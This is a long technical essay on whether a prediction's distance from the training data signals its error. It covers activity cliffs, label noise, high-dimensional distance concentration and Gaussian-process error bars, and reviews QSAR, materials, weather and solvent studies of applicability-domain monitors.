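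Activity cliffs can be partly predicted. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) trained a model on 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by a small modification, with potencies against 50 targets. The model ranked the most cliff-prone position on a molecule first 53% of the time, against 27% for guessing. It did not reliably predict which modification to make there, with a rank correlation of 0.27 overall and −0.31 for molecules with unfamiliar cores. A monitor could therefore assign lower confidence to predictions around sensitive positions, but it would need measured potencies to identify them.

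The number of cliffs also depends on the measure of similarity. Among the same 1,924 compounds tested against a coronavirus enzyme, Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues counted 142 cliff pairs with one fingerprint and similarity measure and 7,903 with another, both at a cutoff of 90%. Part of that 55-fold difference arises because the cutoff is not equally strict for every measure. The second count used Dice similarity, and a Dice similarity of 0.9 equals a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.82 on the same fingerprint. But some of it reflects a real difference in what the representations record. The fingerprints in the study give stereoisomers, molecules with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space, a distance of zero, so no finite L fits the data if two stereoisomers differ in potency.

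### Wrong labels and jumping answers

A model can also be wrong at zero distance because its training label was wrong. The bound uses the model's error against the truth at xᵢ, but a developer can compute only the difference between the model's answer and the label. If labels can be off by as much as c, the ceiling rises by c:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ| + c + (L + L̂)·d(x, xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label. A model that has memorised its training set has no measured error there, and may still be off by c at every training point. Distance can't help with this part of the error, since it is the same at every distance.

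In chemistry c is often large. Van Tilborg and colleagues averaged repeated measurements of the same molecule and discarded a molecule only if their standard deviation exceeded one log unit, a factor of ten. Even this loose cutoff removed about 4% of molecules. Noise can also make cliffs appear where none exist. If each potency carries a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, two molecules with the same true potency will appear to differ more than tenfold about 16% of the time. Noise also undermines estimates of L from data, as Knuth and colleagues point out, because two different labels for one input make the slope infinite.

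The model's smoothness is the only premise its developer can enforce. Each layer of a typical neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. These limits multiply, so ten layers that can each double a difference could together enlarge it 1,024 times. Ataei and colleagues rescale the matrices during training to keep the overall limit low. An external monitor can't read the weights to check this. If it can query the model, it can compare how much the output changes with how much the input changes for pairs of nearby inputs, but the largest ratio it finds shows only that L̂ is at least that large.

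Developers often don't enforce smoothness, so small changes to an input can have large effects on the output. Knuth and colleagues cite forecasts of stock prices and power consumption that went badly wrong after small departures from the training data. In image recognition, changes too slight for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. The true answer stays the same, and the altered image is almost as close to the training data as the original, so distance doesn't reveal the error. A classifier's answer has to jump where it switches from one category to another, though its underlying scores can change smoothly.

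### Distances in many dimensions

Even a sensible distance can become uninformative when the representation is long. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum with one term for each of the m numbers in the representation. If the terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to m while its random variation grows only as √m. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives what this means for the distances themselves:

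standard deviation / mean ≈ σ / (2μ√m)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one term. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) are μ = 1/6 and σ = √(7/180), so the ratio is about 0.59/√m. Distances vary by about 19% of their mean with 10 descriptors and by 6% with 100. With 768 numbers, a common length for the representation of a text, they vary by 2%. Nearly all pairs of inputs are then about 11.3 apart, give or take 0.24.

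In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this result in the late 1990s. Whenever the variation in distance shrinks relative to its mean in this way, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. They saw the effect in simulations with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Under these conditions, a distance-based monitor gives nearly the same score to every ordinary input, and small, accidental differences in measurement determine which one looks riskiest.

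The theorem has exceptions, and real data often fall under them. If all the descriptors rise and fall together, the points lie on a line, and adding more descriptors doesn't reduce the contrast between near and far points. If the data form tight clusters and the query belongs to one, the points in that cluster are clearly nearer than the rest. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that contrast fades more slowly when dimensions depend on each other. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional data sets vary in only a few ways, and that nearest-neighbour classifiers still work reasonably well on them, whereas full concentration of distances would have reduced the classifiers to guessing.

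Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Curse Revisited*. They argue that the concern should be whether the nearest neighbour in noisy data is also the nearest in the underlying noise-free data, rather than whether contrast is low. Suppose y is closer to x than z is in the noise-free data. As the number of dimensions, m, increases, the probability that the noisy distances preserve this order approaches 1 if the gap between the two noise-free squared distances grows faster than √m, and 1/2 if it grows more slowly. Using many descriptors therefore does no harm if each adds some relevant information. But adding descriptors that are pure noise to a few good ones leaves the gap fixed, so the probability approaches 1/2.

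Concentration also helps a monitor detect foreign inputs. In the example with 768 numbers, suppose we add 0.2 to every number in an otherwise ordinary query. Its typical distance to the training points rises from 11.3 to 12.6, an increase of about five standard deviations. Distance can therefore reveal an input that differs consistently from ordinary ones, even if it fails to rank the ordinary ones.

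A representation can lose contrast in practice, too. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues measured distances between molecules in the representation of ChemBERTa, a neural network trained on molecules written as text. The distances varied by only 4% to 5% of their mean, compared with as much as 47% for one fingerprint. Activity cliffs were just as common among ChemBERTa's closest pairs as among its other pairs, so closeness in that representation did not indicate similar potency.

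### The error bar of a Gaussian process

The bound gives a worst case. A Gaussian process starts from similar premises and gives a probable error instead. It treats the truth as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, a definition that Broderick (2026) uses in a tutorial. A kernel states how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is

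k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the truth's variation and ℓ, the lengthscale, sets how far apart two inputs can be before their answers become unrelated. The kernel takes over the work of two premises, that similar inputs have similar answers and that d measures the right similarity. The process then conditions on the training data. Its prediction passes through the labels, if they are free of noise, and its variance at a new input x is

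v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X stands for the training inputs and K is the table of kernel values between them. With a single training point and s = 1, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). The table compares the resulting error bar, the square root of v, with the ceiling from the earlier example.

| Distance to the training point | Ceiling, 0.1 + d | Error bar, ℓ = 1 | Error bar, ℓ = 5 |
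|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The error bar grows with distance but levels off at s, because far from the data it reflects only the initial assumption about how much the truth varies. If the truth keeps rising beyond the data, the error bar will be too small. The error bar also depends heavily on ℓ, as the row for distance 2 shows. Adding the noise variance to the diagonal of K accounts for noisy labels and keeps the error bar above zero at the training points.

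Long representations also cause trouble here. At a distance of 11.3 and with ℓ = 1, the correlation between two inputs is about 10⁻²⁸, so the process treats every new input as unrelated to all its data and gives them all the same error bar. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, remedy this by assuming longer lengthscales when there are more dimensions. Scaling ℓ with √m raises the correlation here to 0.92. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest solution so far. However, both works are about searching for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, and a process can guide such a search well without having accurate error bars.

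The formula for v, given in the lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes*, contains the training inputs but not their labels. For fixed s and ℓ, two neighbouring molecules with equal potencies produce the same error bar as two whose potencies differ a thousandfold. Developers usually fit s and ℓ to the labels, so cliffs do affect the error bars somewhat, typically by shortening ℓ. But the kernel above has one lengthscale for the whole space, so cliffs in one family of molecules widen the error bars for every other family, and the bars near the cliffs can still be too narrow.

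Ataei and colleagues call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises steadily with the distance to the nearest training point, and they consider this a central requirement. An estimate can meet this requirement whether or not the model's errors also rise with distance.

A monitor that uses a Gaussian process to judge some other model has one more gap to fill. The variance v describes how uncertain the process is about the truth, and the other model's answer plays no part in it. If the process predicts m(x) and its assumptions hold, the expected squared error of the other model is

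(f̂(x) − m(x))² + v(x)

An input-only monitor can compute v(x) but not the first term. At distance 0.2 from the training point, with ℓ = 1, the error bar is 0.20. If the model's answer differs from the process's prediction by 0.5, the model's expected error is about 0.54.

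## Whether the monitor must see inputs as the model does

The fourth premise requires the monitor's distance measure to capture the similarity that matters for the answer. The monitor doesn't have to use the model's own representation, which an external monitor often can't access if the model is closed. More than twenty years ago, chemists began testing how much it matters whether the monitor uses it.

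### Similarity in the monitor's own terms

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, used 20 in-house Merck data sets on the activity of molecules. They held out some of the molecules, built models from the rest, and looked for a measure that separated well-predicted molecules from badly predicted ones. Two measures were useful: the similarity between a molecule and its nearest training molecule, and the number of training molecules whose similarity to it exceeded a chosen cutoff. Typical errors were smallest for molecules with a very similar training molecule or with many training molecules above the cutoff.

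This held for every modelling method and set of descriptors tested. It also held when the similarity measure used a different descriptor from the model's, so a monitor with access only to the training molecules can still rank predictions by reliability.

The trend was weaker when the training set was diverse. It was stronger in data sets where similar structures more often had similar activities, which is the first premise of the argument from distance. Sheridan and colleagues checked this with a Patterson plot, which compares the difference in activity with the difference in structure for many pairs of molecules. Because the plot needs only structures and activities, someone with the training data can check whether distance is likely to work before looking at any model.

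Liu, Glover and colleagues (2018), in *General Approach to Estimate Error Bars for Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship Predictions*, found the same independence with a different score. Their score adds up contributions from every training molecule and gives closer ones more weight, so a molecule close to twenty training molecules scores higher than a molecule close to one. The score correlated well with prediction error in all eight data sets they tested, four of acute toxicity and four of other properties, regardless of the modelling method or the descriptors.

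### Fourteen scores for twelve models

Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008), in *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*, compared many monitors on many models. The models predict, on a logarithmic scale, the concentration at which a chemical halves the growth of *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled organism. Five research groups had built eleven models from the same 644 molecules, using different descriptors and methods. The average of the eleven served as a twelfth model. The test molecules were 339 others from the same collection and 110 from a later publication.

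Most of the groups had their own score for how far a molecule lay from their model. Tetko and colleagues added a few more, for a total of 14, and applied each one to every model. In most of the 168 combinations, the score and the model used different descriptions of the molecule.

To judge a score, they sorted the molecules by it, cut the sorted list into equal groups of at least 30, and calculated the typical error in each group, allowing that error only to rise with the score. Then they tested whether these separate error figures described the data significantly better than one figure for all the molecules. If not, the score failed for that model. The table gives the results for seven of the scores. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 14 (worst), and failures are counted out of 12 models.

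| Score | Average rank, new molecules | Failures, leave-one-out | Failures, five-fold | Failures, new molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the eleven models' predictions | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of 100 neural networks' predictions | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, Dragon descriptors | 5.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leverage, from a partial least squares model | 6.3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanimoto similarity, fragments | 6.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
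| Leverage, from a six-descriptor linear model | 11.1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Euclidean distance, fragments | 12.1 | 10 | 3 | 11 |

Leverage failed in 10 of 24 cases in leave-one-out testing, mostly because of how the groups had measured their errors. This test predicts each molecule with a model built from the other 643. Most groups had already used all 644 molecules to choose their descriptors, so the molecule left out had influenced its own prediction. One model had a typical error of 0.24 log units in this test and 0.51 on the first set of new molecules. Tetko and colleagues then divided the training set into five parts and chose the descriptors again each time they held one part out. Failures across all 14 scores fell from 47 to 3, and leverage no longer failed at all.

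Leverage still separated good predictions from bad ones only weakly. For the six-descriptor linear model, the typical error on new molecules was 0.5 log units in the group with the lowest leverage and 0.66 in the group with the highest. When molecules were grouped by the spread among the eleven models' predictions instead, the errors were 0.36 and 1.2. Leverage used the same six descriptors as the linear model, while most of the eleven models described molecules in other ways. The score developed for a particular model did not work best on that model, although Tetko and colleagues had thought it might.

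The two fragment scores give more evidence that matching the model's representation is not enough. Three of the twelve models were built on the same kind of fragments that these scores use. Euclidean distance between fragment counts failed on new molecules for 11 of the 12 models, so it must have failed for at least two of those three. Tanimoto similarity on the same fragments did not fail for any model.

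One likely reason is that Euclidean distance between fragment counts depends on a molecule's size. Two small molecules with three different fragments each, none of them shared, are √6 apart, or about 2.4. Two large molecules with 40 fragments each, 35 of them shared, are √10 apart, or about 3.2. By this measure the small molecules are closer, although they share no fragments. Their Tanimoto similarity is 0, while that of the large pair is 35/45, or 0.78. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than whether the monitor and the model use the same descriptors.

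### Disagreement and distance

Tetko and colleagues call all 14 scores "distances to models", but the best ones use the standard deviation of several trained models' predictions to measure how much the models disagree, rather than measuring the distance between inputs.

The difference was clear for one of the models, a set of neural networks, on its training molecules. Its average error was 0.19 log units (a factor of 1.5) where the eleven models nearly agreed and 0.78 (a factor of 6) where they disagreed most. Grouping the molecules by a Euclidean distance instead gave average errors of 0.31 and 0.57 (factors of 2 and 3.7). But on the new molecules, the two scores did about equally well for this model.

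The spread of the eleven models' predictions also has an advantage over an input-only monitor, because it includes the prediction being judged. Suppose ten models predict a toxicity of 1.0 and the eleventh predicts 2.1. Including the eleventh prediction raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.33, so that model's unusual answer is enough to trigger a warning. The score is still external, but computing it requires the model's answer. When the score is used to judge the twelfth model, it includes all the predictions that make up that model's answer.

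The spread of the 100 neural networks' predictions avoids this problem when it is used to judge one of the other ten individual models. It is then an input-only monitor, because it doesn't use that model's answer. It is still not a novelty measure, because the networks learned from the toxicity labels. The spread was the best score for 10 of the 12 models in five-fold testing and came second on average on the new molecules.

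A separate test makes this stronger. Toxicologists had built a simple model of the same kind of toxicity from two descriptors:

log(1/IGC₅₀) = 0.545·log P + 16.2·A_max − 5.91

IGC₅₀ is the concentration that halves growth, log P measures how readily the chemical moves from water into an oily solvent, and A_max is a calculated measure of how readily the molecule accepts electrons. The model's typical error was 0.31 log units on its own data and 0.54 on the 110 later molecules. Its developers found that a molecule's distance from the centre of the training data, measured in the model's two descriptors, did not separate small errors from large ones. Tetko's laboratory also reported no relationship between error and distance for this model in a slide (VCCLAB, 2006).

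The spread of the 100 networks' predictions did separate them, on both the training data and the new molecules. The two-descriptor model was not one of the eleven and shared neither descriptors nor method with the networks, so the result can't come from the model's own answer entering the score. The toxicologists had also excluded eight outliers from their equation, and the networks' predictions varied widely for five of them. The monitor therefore worked using a different description of the molecules from the model's, although a distance in the model's own descriptors had failed.

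The toxicity labels are a plausible reason. Distance ignores whether a molecule's neighbours are equally toxic, but models trained on the labels will probably disagree more where the neighbours differ in toxicity. Even the better Euclidean distances in this study depended partly on the labels. For example, the distance on Dragon descriptors is an average over 542 nearest-neighbour models, each with its own descriptors, chosen because they predicted toxicity well.

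Some of the pattern that the models share may come from measurement error. From repeated experiments on 51 molecules, Tetko and colleagues estimated this error at 0.38 log units for chemicals that react with the organism's molecules and 0.21 for those that act as narcotics. Suppose a model is off from the true toxicity by 0.4 on both kinds. If the measurement error is independent of the model's error, the model will appear to be off by √(0.4² + 0.38²), or 0.55, on the reactive chemicals and by 0.45 on the narcotic ones. A monitor that only recognised reactive chemicals would then seem to predict every model's errors, even though the models were equally accurate on both kinds.

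Disagreement also lost some of its advantage when Tetko and colleagues used it to forecast errors. They estimated the relationship between score and error on the training molecules, then applied it to the first set of new molecules. The networks' spread forecast the errors significantly better than a single figure for all molecules in only 6 of the 12 models. One leverage score did so for three models, and one Euclidean distance did so for one. The scores were better at comparing whole sets of molecules, and all 14 correctly predicted larger errors on the second set than on the first.

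Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010), in *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems*, repeated the comparison on a yes-or-no task, with 30 models that predict whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Scores based on an ensemble of models again did systematically better than the others. These scores picked out a group of 30% to 60% of the compounds on which predictions were about 90% accurate, which is roughly the rate at which laboratories agree with each other on this test. Leverage could not pick out such a group for any of the models it was applied to.

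Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that on four toxicity data sets, their input-only score correlated with error better than the variance among the tree predictions in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies, because the data sets were different and the trees in one forest share a method and a set of descriptors, whereas Tetko's eleven models differed in both. But it does mean that a well-chosen distance can predict error at least as well as some forms of disagreement.

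On average, the order of difficulty among molecules was the same across the models in Tetko and colleagues' study, but some models were more accurate than others. Typical errors on the first set of new molecules ranged from 0.40 to 0.57 log units. Tetko and colleagues concluded that a prediction's error depends on how the molecule relates to the training set, and hardly at all on the descriptors or method. This conclusion is too strong if it means that all models are equally good.

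### When the monitor's description misses what matters

The chemical studies used descriptors and fragments that have some bearing on how a molecule behaves. An arbitrary description may not.

*Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a blog post by the drug-discovery company Variational AI, examines whether an image classifier does worse on photographs that differ more, pixel by pixel, from its training images. The photographs come from ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Two images of the same kind of object were typically no closer by this measure than two images of different kinds. The classifier, a neural network called ResNeXt, still classified 80.9% of images correctly, and the probability it gave to the right answer was unrelated to the distance to the nearest training image. The post covers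 only one classifier and gives no figure for the correlation, so it is weak evidence about image recognition in general.

A monitor that uses pixel distance can give a harmless change a higher anomaly score than a harmful one. For example, a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 moves the image a distance of √(50,176 × 0.05²), or 11.2, without changing what it shows. Changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each moves it only √(100 × 0.5²), or 5, but that can be enough to turn the 3 on a distant speed sign into an 8.

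The same post found the usual pattern in chemistry, where errors in predicting how strongly molecules block 37 proteins rose with fingerprint distance. This held for several kinds of model, including the company's own neural network, and for random forests it also held with other fingerprints. So whether a monitor can use a different description of the inputs from the model's seems to depend on the field. Common fingerprints all record pieces of a molecule that can affect binding, whereas a single pixel's brightness has almost no bearing on what a picture shows.

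Even in chemistry, a description of the input can suit one property and not another. *A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested models of deep eutectic solvents, liquid mixtures that melt at a lower temperature than their ingredients. For density, refractive index and surface tension, errors were generally larger in the quarter of the test data farthest from the training data than in the nearest quarter. For electrical conductivity, the pattern was irregular. Conductivity depends strongly on temperature, and the study concludes that its fixed descriptors don't consistently capture the similarity that matters for conductivity. A monitor that works for density therefore needs a new test before it is used for conductivity.

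*Odor-Sight* goes further and argues that a monitor should use the model's own learned representation. It argues that a domain defined by outside descriptors will accept some molecules that the model handles badly and reject others that it handles well, because those descriptors measure similarity without reference to the model. The example is imatinib, the drug that looked unfamiliar by fingerprint but familiar atom by atom. The monitor compares each atom of a new molecule with 25,000 atoms from the training set and averages the distances to the five nearest. The molecule's score is the largest of these averages.

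Imatinib shows that the two descriptions can disagree, and the model classified it correctly. But it is only one molecule, and an easy one to classify, because it weighs nearly 500 daltons and the developers put the upper limit for a molecule to have a smell at around 300. Molecular weight is one of the model's inputs, so the model may have been right because the molecule is heavy rather than because its atoms are familiar. The main text also doesn't report how well fingerprint distance ranked the model's mistakes, so it doesn't show that the internal score did better.

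The choice of layer also mattered. The monitor's AUROC of 0.738 came from the network's third layer, where each atom still has its own description. At the final layer, after the network had pooled these descriptions, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The model's own representation can therefore be as uninformative as a badly chosen outside one, so a developer has to test which layer works.

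A cautious developer can require an input to be close to the training data under both descriptions. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, a study of models that predict what a molecule smells like, counts a molecule as inside the domain only if it passes two checks. Its fingerprint must be at least 50% similar to that of some training molecule, and its distance to the training set in the model's own features must be within a limit. For neural networks, the second check uses internal features, so the combined monitor is not external. It would reject any molecule that, like imatinib, passes one check and fails the other.

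### Inputs that the monitor cannot tell apart

A monitor can't distinguish two inputs that have the same description. If g(x) is the monitor's description of an input x, its score is some function s(g(x)), so x₁ and x₂ get the same score whenever g(x₁) = g(x₂). The monitor then has to accept both or reject both, even if the model is right about x₁ and wrong about x₂. More training data or a better choice of s won't help.

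This limits the monitor's AUROC. Suppose a crude monitor can only sort 100 inputs into two kinds, with 50 of each. The model gets 10 of the first kind wrong and 30 of the second, so the monitor does best by giving every input of the second kind a higher risk score. The 40 failures and 60 successes form 2,400 pairs of one failure and one success. In 30 × 40 = 1,200 pairs, the failure is of the second kind and the success is of the first, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 10 × 20 = 200 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. The remaining 1,000 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or about 0.71, which is the highest possible for a monitor that can only distinguish these two kinds.

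Some molecular fingerprints describe two stereoisomers identically. A model that uses three-dimensional descriptors may be right about one stereoisomer and wrong about the other, and a monitor that uses one of these fingerprints can't tell which prediction is wrong.

The model can also describe two stereoisomers identically when one is toxic and the other is harmless. It then gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about exactly one of them. A monitor that copied the model's representation could not identify which one, and reading the model's activations would not help, because they would be identical too. A monitor that recorded how the atoms are arranged in space might learn the difference. This is a reason to want a monitor that describes inputs differently from the model, provided that its description includes something relevant that the model's leaves out.

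### One ranking for every model

An input-only monitor is also limited because it never sees the model's answer. Even when its description is perfect, it gives an input the same score whichever model is in use, though two models trained on the same data may make different mistakes.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 inputs. A is wrong on inputs 1 to 20 and B is wrong on inputs 6 to 25. A monitor that flags inputs 1 to 20 is perfect for A. For B, the same flags catch the 15 errors on inputs 6 to 20, miss the five on inputs 21 to 25, and reject five correct answers on inputs 1 to 5. B is therefore wrong on five of the 80 answers the monitor accepts, an error rate of 6.25%. Flagging inputs 1 to 25 would catch every error by either model, but it would reject five correct answers from each.

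The cost to the ranking as a whole depends on how many errors the models don't share. Suppose each model makes n errors on N inputs, and m of these are errors that the other model doesn't make. Take an input that only A gets wrong and an input that only B gets wrong. A good ranking for A puts the first one higher, and a good ranking for B puts the second one higher. One ranking can't do both. There are m² such pairs, and each model's AUROC is an average over n(N − n) pairs, so

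average AUROC of the two models ≤ 1 − m² / (2n(N − n))

For A and B, with m = 5, the ceiling is 0.992. It would be 0.875 if they shared no errors. One ranking can therefore work quite well for both models, even though a fixed set of flags that is perfect for one misses a quarter of the other's errors.

The models of mutations suggest how much two models' errors overlap in practice. A typical model was right about 80% of the time, and two models gave the same answer for 83% of compounds on average. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is wrong. Out of 100 compounds, then, two typical models would disagree on 17. Each would make 20 errors, about 8.5 of which the other did not make. They would share the other 11.5, far more than the four they would share if their errors were independent. But flags that perfectly matched one model's errors would catch only 58% of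 the other's.

The spread of Tetko's eleven models has this limit too. It includes every model's prediction, but it gives each molecule a single score for all twelve models. On the new molecules, it was still the best of the 14 scores for 11 of the twelve models, which suggests that those models made larger errors on much the same molecules. To catch the errors that only one model makes, a monitor needs evidence about that model, such as its answers or a record of its past mistakes. Likewise, if a developer replaces a model with a new version trained on the same data, an input-only monitor will flag the same inputs as before, even if the new version makes mistakes on different ones.

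## Measurements of error against distance

Sheridan, Tetko and their colleagues measured error against distance in models of small molecules. Researchers have since run similar tests on models of materials, weather and soil life, and six studies from 2026 give enough detail to compare. Error rises clearly with distance in three of them, though not for everything their models predict. In the other three, the trend is flat, weak or irregular.

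### Where error rises with distance

A machine-learned force field computes the energy of a group of atoms, the force on each atom and the stress in the material. It approximates quantum-mechanical calculations with much less computation. *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (Du, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models on 7,599 computed structures, each with at least five elements mixed in substantial proportions. Structures with three or four elements dominate the public training sets.

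For nine of the models, the researchers measured how far each structure lay from the training data. They described each atom by the arrangement of its neighbours and measured its distance from the most similar atom of the same element in the training data. A structure's distance was the 95th percentile of its atoms' distances, so a structure counts as distant if one atom in twenty has unfamiliar surroundings. The method requires only a rough idea of which training sets a model learned from, not access to its internals.

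The median force error was 1.59 to 2.49 times as large in the farthest quarter of the structures as in the nearest, depending on the model, and the median stress error was 2.32 to 3.94 times as large. The energy error showed almost no trend with distance, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. Du and colleagues point out that forces and stresses are slopes of the energy, and a model can have the right energy at a point but the wrong slope. Cancellation may also contribute, because errors in different atoms' shares of the energy can offset each other, while the force error is an average of magnitudes, which cannot cancel.

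*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (Meng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for materials with unusual work functions, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material's surface. The researchers trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces and measured distance with the density score of Schultz and colleagues. The model had larger errors and less accurate error bars on groups of surfaces with higher scores. They set the cutoff at a score of 0.97, where the typical error reached about half the spread of the true values.

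They then applied this check to about 11 million candidate surfaces and kept 10.5 million. They ran the later quantum-mechanical calculations only on surfaces that passed, so the search doesn't show whether the rejected predictions were worse. In another test, the model's error depended heavily on the kind of novelty. The average error was 0.10 electronvolts in a random split and 0.12 for surfaces of materials absent from training, but 1.87 when they trained the model only on work functions between 2 and 10 electronvolts and tested it on values outside that range. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range. The density score may catch some of these cases, since it flagged every surface above 7 electronvolts in the full data set.

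The closest relationship between distance and error comes from weather. Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is more*, built a model that sharpens weather maps of the Montreal and Ottawa region from a resolution of 32 kilometres to 1 kilometre. They trained it 24 times on different selections from eight months and tested it on the months left out. To measure distance, they placed each month on a plane with temperature on one axis and humidity on the other. The distance d runs from the centre of the training data to the centre of the test month, with each axis scaled by the standard deviation of the training data. The typical error in air temperature, in kelvins, followed the line

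error = 0.83 + 2.95·d

with an R² of 0.90 over 112 pairs of a model and a month. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The amount of training data had an R² of only 0.07. For example, a model trained on one July was off by 26.7 K in January. Adding a second July left the error at 26.6 K, but adding two Mays as well cut it to 14.3 K.

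Distant months might simply have been harder to predict, so Marey and colleagues also tried interpolating the coarse maps, which involves no learning. Interpolation had an error of 3.1 K in the median month and 5.2 K in the farthest January. Cold months are therefore somewhat harder, but most of the model's error in those months came from extrapolation. Beyond a distance of about 0.8, interpolation was more accurate than the model.

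The strength of the relationship depended on the definition of distance. In a pilot with 45 pairs, Marey and colleagues compared several definitions. They fitted a line for each and scored it on months left out of the fit.

| Definition of distance | R² on months left out |
|---|---|
| Beyond the edge of the training data, 90th percentile of the month's samples | 0.938 |
| Beyond the edge of the training data, average over the month's samples | 0.934 |
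| To the centre, each axis scaled separately | 0.902 |
| To the two nearest training samples, average | 0.892 |
| To the nearest training sample | 0.887 |
| To the centre, allowing for correlation between the axes (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.731 |
| Share of the month's samples outside the training data | 0.657 |

Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to leverage and is in principle the more careful measure, did badly here because the correlation between temperature and humidity changes with the training selection. The two rise together in some of the eight months and move in opposite directions in others. The share of samples outside did worst because it ignores how far outside they are. A plain box worked better for drawing the edge than a convex hull, a set of balls around the training samples or a density estimate. With the tighter shapes, almost every month had a few samples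 outside, so its distance was never zero.

The same distance was a poor predictor of errors in the model's other outputs. The R² was 0.07 for humidity, although humidity is one of the distance's two axes, and 0.38 and 0.22 for the two components of the wind. Adding a second distance, based on winds in the middle of the atmosphere, raised the R² for the east–west wind from 0.09 to 0.63 on months left out of the fit, but neither distance predicted the humidity errors.

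The distance also failed to track the model's error in new places. Vancouver was only 0.33 from the training data in temperature and humidity, and Calgary was 1.75, yet the model's average errors at their weather stations were 5.30 and 5.35 K, compared with 1.77 K in Montreal. The distance does not account for terrain, and elevations in Vancouver's region span 3.8 times the range in the training region.

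### Where the trend is flat, weak or irregular

PFAS are a class of more than 21,000 synthetic fluorinated chemicals, most of which nobody has tested for toxicity. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, trained a model on 209 of them to predict the results of 156 laboratory tests. They measured a compound's nearness to the training data as its average Tanimoto similarity to the five nearest training compounds, and divided the compounds into four equal groups by this measure. AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks active compounds above inactive ones, was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759 from the least similar group to the most similar.

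The result may be flat because the fingerprint doesn't count how many times a fragment occurs, and many PFAS are chains of one repeated fragment. Of the 209 compounds, 54 have the same fingerprint as at least one other, and some differ in length by several carbon atoms. When two compounds with identical fingerprints had results in the same laboratory test, the results were opposite in 37% of cases. Even maximum similarity by this measure is therefore a poor guide to activity. The model takes the molecule's full structure as text input, so it can distinguish compounds that look identical to the monitor.

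Further results from *A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Deep Eutectic Solvent* (Faraji, Brito Santana and colleagues, 2026) help to explain why distance predicts error for the density of these solvents but not for their conductivity. Each solvent mixes two kinds of ingredient. The table gives R² for a model given only the temperature, for the full model on unseen combinations of ingredients and proportions, and for the full model when one ingredient is new. The last case has two figures, one for each kind of ingredient.

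| Property | Temperature only | Full model | Full model, new ingredient | Error as distance grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.56 and 0.60 | generally rises |
| Refractive index | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.65 | generally rises |
| Surface tension | 0.45 | 0.78 | −0.18 and 0.40 | generally rises |
| Conductivity | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.23 and −0.95 | irregular |
| Viscosity | 0.12 | 0.15 | −3.63 and −2.65 | rises strongly in several tests |

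For conductivity, the full model is barely better than one that uses only temperature. Its molecular descriptors therefore carry little usable information about conductivity, and a distance built from them can't carry much more. But the predictions fail when a mixture contains a new ingredient, so novelty matters for conductivity, but the distance doesn't measure it. Copying the value of the most similar known mixture failed in the same way.

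Viscosity fits this explanation less well, because the errors rose with distance even though the descriptors add just as little. Viscosities span a very wide range, so a few thick liquids may account for much of the rise.

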